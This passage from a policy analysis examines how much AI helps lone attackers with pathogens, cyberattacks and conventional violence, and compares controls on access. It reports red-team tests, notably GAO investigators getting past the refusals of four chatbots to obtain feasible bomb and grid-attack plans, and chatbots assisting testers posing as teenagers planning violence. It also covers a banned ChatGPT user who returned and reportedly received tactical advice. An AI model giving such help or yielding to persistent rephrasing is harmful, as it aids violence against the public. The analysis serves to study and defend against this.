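AI systems increasingly provide this kind of help. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), new models could find information that experts struggled to locate online, although their practical value to novices remained uncertain. An October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), cites a study in which models outperformed 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology protocols. Bengio and colleagues add that models can now give advice in real time over video and audio, and can supply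 some kinds of tacit knowledge.

A model can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge better than others. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* distinguishes the muscle memory for handling laboratory equipment, which AI may barely affect, from undocumented adjustments to a protocol that an expert could explain if asked. AI can help with those adjustments. It may also replace some of the knowledge normally divided among specialists on a team, which would matter most to someone working alone.

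Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI-generated instructions can contain serious errors that a beginner would not notice, and that even perfect instructions are explicit knowledge, which doesn't give anyone practical skill. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people have exaggerated this barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive, and they found that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a difficult virology task.

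The Norwegian case is weak evidence about biology because Danzig thought written instructions were most useful in chemistry. The tests with AI models are more relevant, but they show only that the guidance was accurate, not that a novice could have followed it. Settling the disagreement requires trials in which novices attempt the work with and without AI.

If Brent and McKelvey are right, restrictions should target coaching rather than the underlying facts, most of which can no longer be withdrawn. Coaching is easier to withhold than a text because a company that runs a model can stop it from answering, leaving the user with only the advice already given. An open-weight model removes that advantage because the model is a file that anyone can copy.

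## How much does AI add to what one person can do?

Researchers can test directly whether AI coaching makes up for missing skill. In an uplift trial, they recruit people, usually novices, and randomly choose who may use AI models and who has only the internet. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so both groups attempt the same proxy tasks, which are harmless but require similar skills. The researchers compare how many people in each group succeed, ideally using assessors who don't know who had AI access.

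If 10% of the internet group and 15% of the AI group finish, AI has raised the success rate 1.5-fold, or by five percentage points. Both figures matter because a 1.5-fold rise adds very few people when the starting rate is very low. If only one person in a million could succeed before, 1.5 in a million can succeed now.

A trial that compares people with and without access to AI measures whether AI makes an attempt more likely to succeed. It can't show whether AI leads more people to try or increases the worst harm one person could do. Comparing AI with no AI also isn't always the right comparison for judging a policy. If a government restricted only the most capable models, people would still have weaker ones, so the restriction could remove at most the extra help that the restricted models give beyond the weaker ones.

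### Biology at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had an equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

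Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks. With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because far fewer people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

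The trial's counts make a very large effect unlikely. By a rough calculation, AI probably raised the completion rate by no more than about seven percentage points. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had assumed in the epidemic model that a future AI system would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen. The AI models available in mid-2025 probably had a smaller effect than that, at least for people with only eight weeks to learn.

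AI did seem to help people make progress. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group took about six days less. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. But someone who gets further with AI in eight weeks might finish if they had six months.

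Modest gains could also compound over a long project. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. No such compounding has appeared in the trial so far. The same statistical model estimated a 1.3-fold gain for the whole three-task sequence, perhaps because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

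Some of the results support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doubts about how much a model's instructions can help a beginner. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and the AI group requested the right materials no more often than the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if watching someone work teaches things that text does not.

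But other results suggest the opposite. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Few people managed to assemble the DNA, which depends heavily on choosing the right sequences, a task that takes more analysis than manual skill. Hong and colleagues note that newer models specialised for biology make far fewer errors in choosing sequences. The AI help that failed in 2025 may therefore be the easiest kind to improve.

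In a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten novices attempted a standard task in modifying bacteria (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Those with AI did somewhat better, but in a group this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Biology at the desk

AI helps novices much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people on eight sets of biology problems. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). Experts had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

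The gap between these results and those of the laboratory trials has several likely causes. Novices taking a test are given the questions, but at the bench they have to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it. Using the wrong material can ruin a week's work, while a wrong test answer loses one mark. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and practice at observing. Even in the computer trial, novices scored lower than the models did alone, presumably because they overruled good answers or asked poor questions.

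Help with planning falls somewhere between answering test questions and doing laboratory work. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, it asked biologists with doctorates to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a difference too large to put down to chance. No plan was fully viable, and a written plan would still have to be carried out to produce a weapon. But this trial used a much later model than the laboratory trials did.

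By mid-2026 researchers had published about 11 trials that compared people with and without AI on biology tasks. Only the two described above took place in a laboratory, and few of the 11 found a statistically significant difference. None tested experienced biologists in a laboratory. This is a serious gap, because experts can recognise a bad answer and already have the manual skill. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, experts gained more accuracy than students (0.88 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.25), although neither gain was statistically significant. If that pattern is real, AI may first add to what a few already capable people can do, and trials with novices would not detect it.

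The laboratory trials also tested models from 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced several times. The trials are good evidence that AI had not removed the practical barriers by the summer of 2025, but weak evidence about the end of 2026. Nobody has published a comparable trial of the newest models.

In the trial, a novice working without AI in a well-stocked laboratory had about a 7% chance of completing the core tasks in eight weeks. But participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, as an attacker would, and they worked on separate, simplified tasks with a harmless virus. Because of these differences, most novices who wanted a biological weapon would have failed, with or without the AI of 2025.

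AI's main effect on biological attacks so far is probably to make the early stages easier. That could increase the number of people who start, particularly if a chatbot makes the project seem more achievable than it is, but no trial has tested this. AI could also plausibly raise the success rate modestly. The worst possible harm was already extreme without AI, so AI matters mainly because it could let less skilled people come closer to causing it. It could also help experts design something worse, which trials with novices can't measure.

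### Attacks on computer networks

Attacking a computer network consists of reading, writing and running code, which requires no laboratory or manual skill. An AI agent (a model that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools) can do all of this work, so a person may only have to choose the target and let the agent run. The novices in the biology trials, by contrast, had to understand the model's advice and then follow it. Tests of a model working alone are therefore a much better guide to what an individual could do with it in a digital attack than in biology.

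The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended company network from start to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at the task, which would take human experts an estimated 20 hours.

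AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. That range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
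|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%. Even 78% would be remarkable for $168 and no human help. Constantin adds that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

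The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that apply to public users, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. But if someone obtained such a model without safeguards, their lack of skill would no longer do much to prevent an attack.

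The models still have limits. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones but none in the "elite" category. GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced that model, so this limit may not last, but the result suggests that a model that succeeds against a company network won't necessarily succeed against every target.

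Real attacks have also changed, though less dramatically. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyber security, had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agent software built for authorised security testing, often with cheap open models or access bought from illicit resellers.

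The agency describes the result as an uplift in capability, even though the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. Both can be true because agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run on many targets at once. Suppose a person can attack ten organisations a month and breaks into 2% of them, or about one every five months. If an agent attacks 1,000 a month with the same success rate, the person achieves 20 break-ins a month. An uplift trial that measured only the chance of success against one target would find no uplift.

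It is harder to tell how much AI has increased total cybercrime. Three weeks earlier, officials said experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because AI-assisted attacks can become more common as existing criminals change their tools, without a similar rise in the total. Investigators may also identify AI more often now that they are looking for it, and Martin reports that current agents are "noisy" and easy to detect.

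These accounts also do not show how many of the attackers were individuals. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of these agent systems. Many such attackers want money or intelligence, and the NCSC considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

A skilled hacker could have carried out many of these attacks without AI, but more slowly and against fewer targets. An unskilled person could have used ready-made tools against badly protected organisations, but would almost certainly have failed against a network like the one AISI built. AI therefore increases the number of capable attackers and the number of attacks each can make. The most advanced models also increase the chance of success against well-defended targets.

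It is less clear how much AI adds to the worst harm one person could do. AISI's test shows that a model can take over a simulated company's network, but it does not show that one person could use the model to kill large numbers of people. To cause deaths, an attacker would have to disrupt something that lives depend on, such as a hospital or a power supply, and operators can sometimes switch to manual control or repair the damage. Digital attacks have rarely killed people, but this is limited reassurance because they can spread to many places at once. The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, so strengthening the targets is a serious alternative to restricting the models.

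### Guns, bombs and other conventional violence

AI already appears in real plots to kill people. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, looked for cases in Europe and North America in which generative AI had an operational role, excluding propaganda. Its October 2026 report, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, found at least 11 such terrorist and extremist plots since the beginning of 2025 and analysed 12 plots involving chatbots. In one recent case, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that the teenager may have used AI to plan it.

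The British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism has a broader count. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (July 2026) describes more than 30 public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". The organisation links these cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools, to more than 70 deaths. Novinky.cz repeated these totals in November in *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, an article about the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, which killed eight people.

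Neither count shows that AI was necessary for any of these attacks. "Linked to" means that someone used AI and people died, even if AI made no difference. The counts also include attacks by groups. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) describes how a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. ICCT cites interviews in which Boko Haram militants said they used chatbots a lot to improve their weapons and tactics.

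As chatbots become more popular, the number of plots involving AI would rise even if AI were useless to attackers. If there were 100 plots a year and the share in which the plotter consulted a chatbot rose from 10% to 50%, the number involving AI would rise from 10 to 50 with no increase in the total. Chatbots also leave records that police can find and prosecutors can quote, so investigators may notice the use of a chatbot more readily than the use of a library book or a friend's advice.

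A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing comparison. If AI makes an attack R times as likely to succeed, the share of successful AI-assisted attacks that would have failed without it is

1 − 1/R

If R is 1, AI made no difference. In the biology trial, the estimate of R for a typical task was 1.4. If R were the same for these attacks, about 29% of the successful ones would have failed without AI. That would account for about 20 of 70 deaths, assuming AI didn't change how many people each attack killed. But nobody has measured R for shootings or bombings, and there is no good reason to expect it to match the figure for laboratory work.

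Tech Against Terrorism also sent almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses to 27 models. It judged that around a third of the answers (32%, according to DW) gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. This is better evidence of uplift than a case count because it takes into account what an attacker could find without AI. But the test only rated the answers, and the biology trials showed that a novice may fail to benefit from an answer that an assessor considers useful. The test was also limited to single questions in English, and someone who can ask follow-up questions might get more help.

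Attackers' conversations with chatbots would provide better evidence. Researchers with access to them could check whether the attacker already had the information the chatbot gave, whether it was correct, and whether it changed the plan. They could also compare attackers who used chatbots with similar attackers who did not. However, more organised people might be more likely both to use AI and to succeed, which would make the chatbots look more useful than they were.

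How much someone could have done without AI depends greatly on the weapon. A person who already has a gun, a knife or a car needs little expert help to use it, and many people carried out such attacks before chatbots existed. AI might help them choose a target or plan a route, but the attack would probably be possible without it. Explosives require more skill, so AI could add more. In the earlier example, a novice bomber with a 10% chance of success had an expected toll of two deaths, compared with 2.7 for an attacker with a vehicle. If AI raised the novice's chance to 50%, the bomber's expected toll would rise to ten deaths, far more than the vehicle attacker's.

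AI could also affect how many people decide to attack. ICCT cites research suggesting that chatbots' features tend to reinforce a user's radicalisation rather than reduce it. But a chatbot could discourage someone from attacking, or its operator could notice a threat and report it, so the net effect is unknown. The worst possible harm from conventional weapons has probably changed least, because lone attackers could already kill dozens of people with a gun or a vehicle.

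## Can access to dangerous AI capabilities be restricted, and for how long?

Someone who wants AI help with an attack needs a model with the relevant ability, a way to use it and, for many weapons, physical materials. Developers, governments and suppliers can restrict each of these. Their controls stop different people, and most resemble existing restrictions on access to pesticides, bridges, guns or chemicals.

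| Control | Whom it mainly stops | Whom it mainly misses | Closest physical restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous material from training data | People who rely on what the model already knows | People who can supply the missing material | Making domestic gas less toxic |
| Training models to refuse | People who ask openly and give up easily | People who keep trying | A barrier with gaps |
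| Monitoring use | People who reveal their plans | People who reveal little or run a model themselves | Reports of suspicious chemical orders |
| Banning accounts | People who don't come back | People who open another account or go to another company | A shop turning a customer away |
| Verifying identity | Banned users who return under a new name | People with clean records or borrowed identities | A licence |
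| Releasing the strongest capabilities only to vetted users | Most of the public | Insiders and people who buy or steal access | An occupational licence |
| Securing model weights | Thieves | Everyone, once a copy is public | A locked store |
| Controlling physical inputs | People who have to buy materials | People who already have them or need none | Limits on bomb-making chemicals |

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

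A model learns from a collection of text, and its developer can remove documents on a hazardous subject before training. Like the change in Britain's gas supply, this makes the product less dangerous while leaving it available to everyone. It also works against people who have the model's weights (its trained parameters) and can alter them.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant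 text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models in which the researchers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

The effect of filtering can survive a good deal of later retraining, though someone with more text and computing power could retrain a model for longer. The models tested were also far smaller than the leading ones, and a more capable model might work out the missing facts from related science that the filter left in.

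A bigger weakness is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. Much of that information is public, and many AI systems can search the web. If novices mainly need help understanding the facts and finding their mistakes, filtering removes the less important part of the help. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, because much of what an attacker needs to know is also needed to repair software.

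### Refusals and the GAO test

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add separate programs that screen questions and answers. A refusal may stop someone who asks on impulse, but a person who has been planning for weeks can rephrase the request and try again.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested how well refusals by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok stop a persistent user. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, describes the tests. Investigators gave two of the platforms a scenario involving an explosive and the other two a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid. The companies did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO has not disclosed its prompts, the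 detailed instructions it received, or which platform produced which plan.

All four platforms produced a plan that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who confirmed that the explosives would work and that the grid attacks would have an effect. Safeguards on every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them each time.

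One company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. It said that a third had received harmless answers, another third had been refused, and in other cases the model had steered the user towards something less harmful. FedScoop quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh as replying that the investigators still "got the nefarious information that we were after".

Both sides can be right, because a persistent user needs only a few successes. If each attempt has a probability q of getting through, the probability that at least one of n attempts does is

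1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. In practice, people learn from refusals, which improves their chances, but a company may also block some subjects so thoroughly that no number of attempts is enough.

GAO's test shows that the safeguards of spring 2026 did not reliably stop a determined and competent user. It doesn't show how much the platforms helped that user, because no comparison group made plans using only a search engine. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but reports that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. If that is right, AI removes some of the time and effort that makes less committed plotters give up. But GAO did not test whether a novice could carry out the resulting plan.

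The test is also too small to rank the companies, because each platform had only one scenario and some scenarios may be easier than others. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models and told GAO it designs its safeguards in layers because any single one can fail. The companies generally pointed to their existing policies and said models make mistakes or technology cannot prevent every misuse. All four said their products had improved since the test. That is plausible after more than six months, but only another covert test could show whether the improvements are enough.

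Someone refused by one company's chatbot can also try another's. GMA's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!': Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* describes a test of ten chatbots by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight of the chatbots assisted them in more than half of their responses, and the other two did so less often. The results suggest that companies differ in how often their chatbots assist, although the test didn't measure what a teenager could have done with the answers.

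Differences between companies weaken even good safeguards. Suppose nine of ten companies refuse every dangerous request and the tenth refuses none. A person who tries them in random order will reach the tenth after five or six attempts on average. Because the nine already refuse every dangerous request, only bringing the tenth up to their standard would help. Bridge barriers prevent suicides even when other means are nearby, because many people in a suicidal crisis don't go elsewhere. There is less reason to expect this of someone planning an attack, particularly when the alternative is another website.

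### Monitoring, bans and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Companies also look for signs of violence in what users write. Usually an automated system flags a conversation and a person then reviews it. This resembles the duty on European shops to report suspicious chemical purchases. Such monitoring can work well on people who reveal their intentions, as nearly half of American mass shooters did, but it misses people who reveal little and cannot cover a model running on someone's own computer.

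OpenAI had such a system in June 2025, when it flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that a human reviewer considered whether the account had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Mother Jones (2026) reports that the conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, and that a group of employees debated a referral before company leaders decided against it.

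About eight months later, in February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, two of them relatives at home and six at the secondary school. The attacker then died by suicide.

OpenAI has said that the attacker continued to have conversations with ChatGPT on a second account after being banned (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). After the authorities released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered the account and gave it to the police. O'Leary acknowledges that the company already had a system for recognising banned users who returned, and that it had missed the attacker.

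The content of those conversations is less certain. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises a September magazine article which reported that ChatGPT had given the attacker tactical advice about mass killing. The article did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment when the summary appeared. The second account and its continued use are well documented, but the report of tactical advice, though serious, is unconfirmed. Even if accurate, it does not establish that the advice changed the attack.

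This is a clear case of displacement. The attacker only had to open a new account with the same company and did not need a different chatbot or another kind of help. O'Leary does not say when the attacker opened the second account, so the ban may have interrupted the conversations for months or hardly at all.

The ban may also have made the attacker harder to watch. The banned account had a history of alarming messages, and OpenAI had not connected the attacker's new account with that history. Banning a dangerous user without telling anyone can therefore make the person harder to detect, while restricting them only until they register again.

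No one knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police had already visited the home because of mental health crises. They had seized guns there, then returned them after the lawful owner asked for them. A referral from OpenAI might have given them a reason to keep the guns or speak to the attacker, but they might have judged the messages too vague to act on.

The attacker may have had human help too. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that he had given the attacker advice and money. If the allegation is true, the attacker was not strictly a lone actor, and a chatbot that refused every request would have removed only one source of help.

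OpenAI has since changed its rules so that reviewers can consider a referral even if a user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that the company would now report the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Victims and their families allege in lawsuits that OpenAI's safety team had recommended a referral and that public relations officials overruled it. Bond reports that OpenAI denies public relations played any part in the decision.

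Lower thresholds for flagging users catch more dangerous people but produce many more false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning an attack. A system that flags 90% of the planners and only 0.01% of everyone else would flag 45 planners and about 50,000 other people. Roughly one flagged user in 1,100 would be dangerous. Human reviewers can narrow the list, but the police could not investigate every alert in depth, and reviewers who try to send them fewer cases will sometimes dismiss a real attacker.

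### Verified identities and vetted users

Banning accounts works better if the company knows who its users are. Suppose each attempt at a dangerous request has a 1% chance of getting through, and the company bans any account after ten attempts. A person with one account then has about a 10% chance of success, but someone who can open 30 accounts gets 300 attempts and about a 95% chance. If the company allows only one account for each verified person, the chance stays at about 10%.

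A determined user could get around a cap on attempts by opening several accounts or using several companies' models, much as a buyer can get around limits on painkiller pack sizes by visiting several shops. Verifying identity stops people from evading the cap with extra accounts at one company. To stop them from moving between companies, the companies would have to share lists of banned users, which raises problems of privacy and error.

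Verification also does not screen out people with no record of misuse. More than 40% of American mass shooters had no known earlier contact with the justice system, and the Bondi Beach gunmen had obtained their guns legally. People can get around verification by borrowing or stealing an identity.

A stricter form of managed access reserves the most dangerous capabilities for people with a recognised need. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to selected organisations that maintain important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and repair weaknesses before attackers had comparable tools. Two months earlier, OpenAI had begun Trusted Access for Cyber, which places fewer restrictions on security professionals who verify their identity. OpenAI's August 2025 documentation for GPT-5 also describes a biology programme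 that offers vetted life-science customers a less restricted version of the model.

These programmes are a form of licensing, which had a poor record with pesticides. But people could use a pesticide already in the home without any check, while a company offering an AI service can check every request because it passes through the company's computers.

Misuse of access is also less damaging than a leaked secret. Suppose a company admits 10,000 vetted users, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the access or losing it to someone else. The company would then expect about ten failures a year. If the users held a secret text, the first leak could give it to everyone, but a company that notices a stolen login can cancel it without affecting the other 9,999 users. The harm depends on how much the intruder can do before the login is cancelled, and even a short intrusion could be serious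 if the model can break into a company network within a day.

British officials have already found attackers buying model access from illicit resellers. Large access programmes are more useful to defenders but harder to supervise. A company can investigate each organisation if it admits only 50, but it has to rely mostly on automated checks when it admits hundreds of thousands of people.

### Weights and open models

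All the controls on use depend on the developer running the model. Anyone who obtains the weights can run it without monitoring or an account, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 kinds of attack that could expose the weights and describes five levels of security, the highest of which is intended to withstand the most capable states.

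Good security should stop most individuals from stealing a model's weights, since they are much less capable than states. But if a thief posts the weights online, other people can get them without stealing them. As with secret texts, one successful theft can undo every earlier success in protecting them. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, which slows some people down, though they can rent it.

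Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights, which lets researchers study the models and lets users run them cheaply and keep their data private. However, if a developer later discovers a dangerous capability, it can remove the official download but not the copies people already have.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), the research group Epoch AI found that open models matched closed models' scores on several tests 5 to 22 months later. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months. The two methods differ, so the gap did not necessarily shrink that much. Both also measure general ability, and an open model might do relatively worse at a dangerous task if its developer had filtered the training data, or relatively better if the task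 resembled something the developer had worked hard to improve.

The lag between closed and open models limits how long a closed model's safeguards can keep a given capability out of reach. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, its developer restricts that ability perfectly, and an open model gains it in July, the restriction has lasted six months. By then the developer may have a stronger model and restrict that one too. Attackers would stay six months behind the best models, but what they can do would keep increasing.

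Six months may be long enough to fix a flaw in widely used software, if its developers learn of the flaw and its users install the update. It is rarely long enough to replace old equipment in hospitals or power stations, or to develop and distribute a new vaccine. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already seen attackers using cheap open models, so defenders no longer have this time to prepare for the more routine kinds of cyberattack.

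Governments could lengthen the lag by requiring developers to test models before publishing their weights and to withhold those that cross a danger threshold. This would work only if all the leading open developers complied, including those in other countries, because a single release would end the restriction. Filtering the training data is the one control on the model itself that can remain effective after publication, but it protects only the models whose developers use it.

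### Controls on DNA and other materials

A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials as well as advice, whichever model the advice comes from. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. As with bomb-making chemicals, the buyer has to approach a stranger who may become suspicious.

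Screening DNA orders does not stop someone who already has a pathogen or can take one from nature, and it depends on every supplier taking part. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) tested screening by ordering pieces of DNA from a dangerous virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. The researchers worked at a university and had expert knowledge, so a novice might have had less success, but the result suggests that screening at the time could not reliably stop a capable buyer.

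At the end of 2025, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law in force that required every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen orders. In 2024 the United States introduced a framework that made federal research funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen. It did not cover buyers without federal funding, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. Britain issued screening guidance in October 2024 but left compliance voluntary. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening a legal duty.

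If screening DNA orders is voluntary, an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't check thoroughly, even if suppliers with 95% of the market do. Pesticide bans had less of this problem because they removed the product from every legal shop at once. Requiring every DNA supplier to screen would come closer to that, although small machines that make DNA in a buyer's own laboratory would need similar controls.

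Most cyberattacks have no comparable bottleneck, because they require a computer and an internet connection, which nobody can sensibly restrict. The nearest physical control is on the specialised chips that run the largest models, but smaller models need fewer of them, and an attacker can rent computing power by the hour. Conventional attacks fall in between, because a shooter needs a gun and a bomber needs chemicals, but guns and chemicals are already in circulation.

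### Which restrictions last?

The fourth premise of the argument for restriction is that developers and governments can keep dangerous capabilities from the people in question. When a capability depends only on software, this is true only for a limited time. Refusals, bans, identity checks and vetted access can all work while the best models stay on a few companies' computers. Once an open model catches up, these measures still stop careless and impulsive people who use the best-known services, but they no longer stop a patient attacker.

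Security can protect model weights for much longer if the developer never publishes them, but nobody can guarantee this, and it does not stop other developers from building an equivalent model. The effect of filtering training data lasts as long as the model exists, unless someone supplies the missing knowledge. An attacker can also choose a model whose developer did not filter the training data.

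Controls on materials are the most likely to last. Better AI does not create more suppliers of synthetic DNA, and each new order gives a supplier another chance to refuse. But AI could weaken these controls by helping people replace restricted materials or make them from unrestricted ones, so suppliers and regulators would have to keep updating what they screen for. Restricting AI access for a few months or years could give them time to close the current gaps in DNA screening.

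## When does restricting access do more good than deterrence?

The threat of punishment and restrictions on access change different terms of the same calculation. For any one kind of attack,

expected harm per year = N × w × u × s × D

where N, w, u and s are, as before, the number of able people, the share who want to attack, the share of those who are undeterred and the chance of success, and D is the average harm a successful attack does.

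Stronger deterrence lowers u. If it stops a further share d of the people who would otherwise attack, and they are as dangerous as the rest, it averts a share d of the harm. A restriction averts

r × (1 − v × k)

where r is the share of attempts it blocks, v the share of blocked people who switch to another means (the letter s now stands for success), and k the expected harm of an attempt by the new means divided by that of the old. Restriction prevents more harm when r × (1 − v × k) is larger than d.

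The deterrence term has no adjustment for offenders switching to other tools, because laws against fraud and murder apply whatever tools they use. A fraudster who stops using AI, for example, still risks prison.

### AI-assisted fraud

The figures in this example and the next are illustrative. Suppose, as in the earlier fraud example, that a 10% chance of conviction deters everyone who expects to make less than $15,000, and a 20% chance deters everyone who expects to make less than $30,000. Suppose also that the active fraudsters' expected gains are spread evenly between $15,000 and $65,000. If the police raise the chance of conviction from 10% to 20%, 30% of the fraudsters give up. Losses to fraud fall by only 17%, because those who give up are the smallest earners.

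Suppose instead that AI companies refuse to write the fraudsters' messages, which blocks 60% of attempts. Nine in ten of the people blocked use another model or write the messages themselves, and their new method brings in 90% as much. The restriction prevents 0.6 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 11%, of the losses.

Deterrence prevents more loss here only if the police can double the chance of conviction, which is difficult when many fraudsters work from abroad. If they raised it from 10% to 12%, losses would fall by about 2.5%, which is less than the restriction would prevent.

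The result also depends on how good the fraudster's alternatives are. Anderljung and Hazell describe a small 2018 experiment in which an automated system sent tailored phishing messages much faster than a human operator, and people clicked on its messages about as often as on the human's. That suggests AI mainly adds speed. A fraudster with no AI might send far fewer messages, and k would be much lower than 0.9. But fraudulent messages often resemble marketing, so it is hard to stop a model from writing them without also hindering honest businesses. If one company refuses a fraudster, he can therefore usually find another model that will write them.

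### A mass-casualty pathogen

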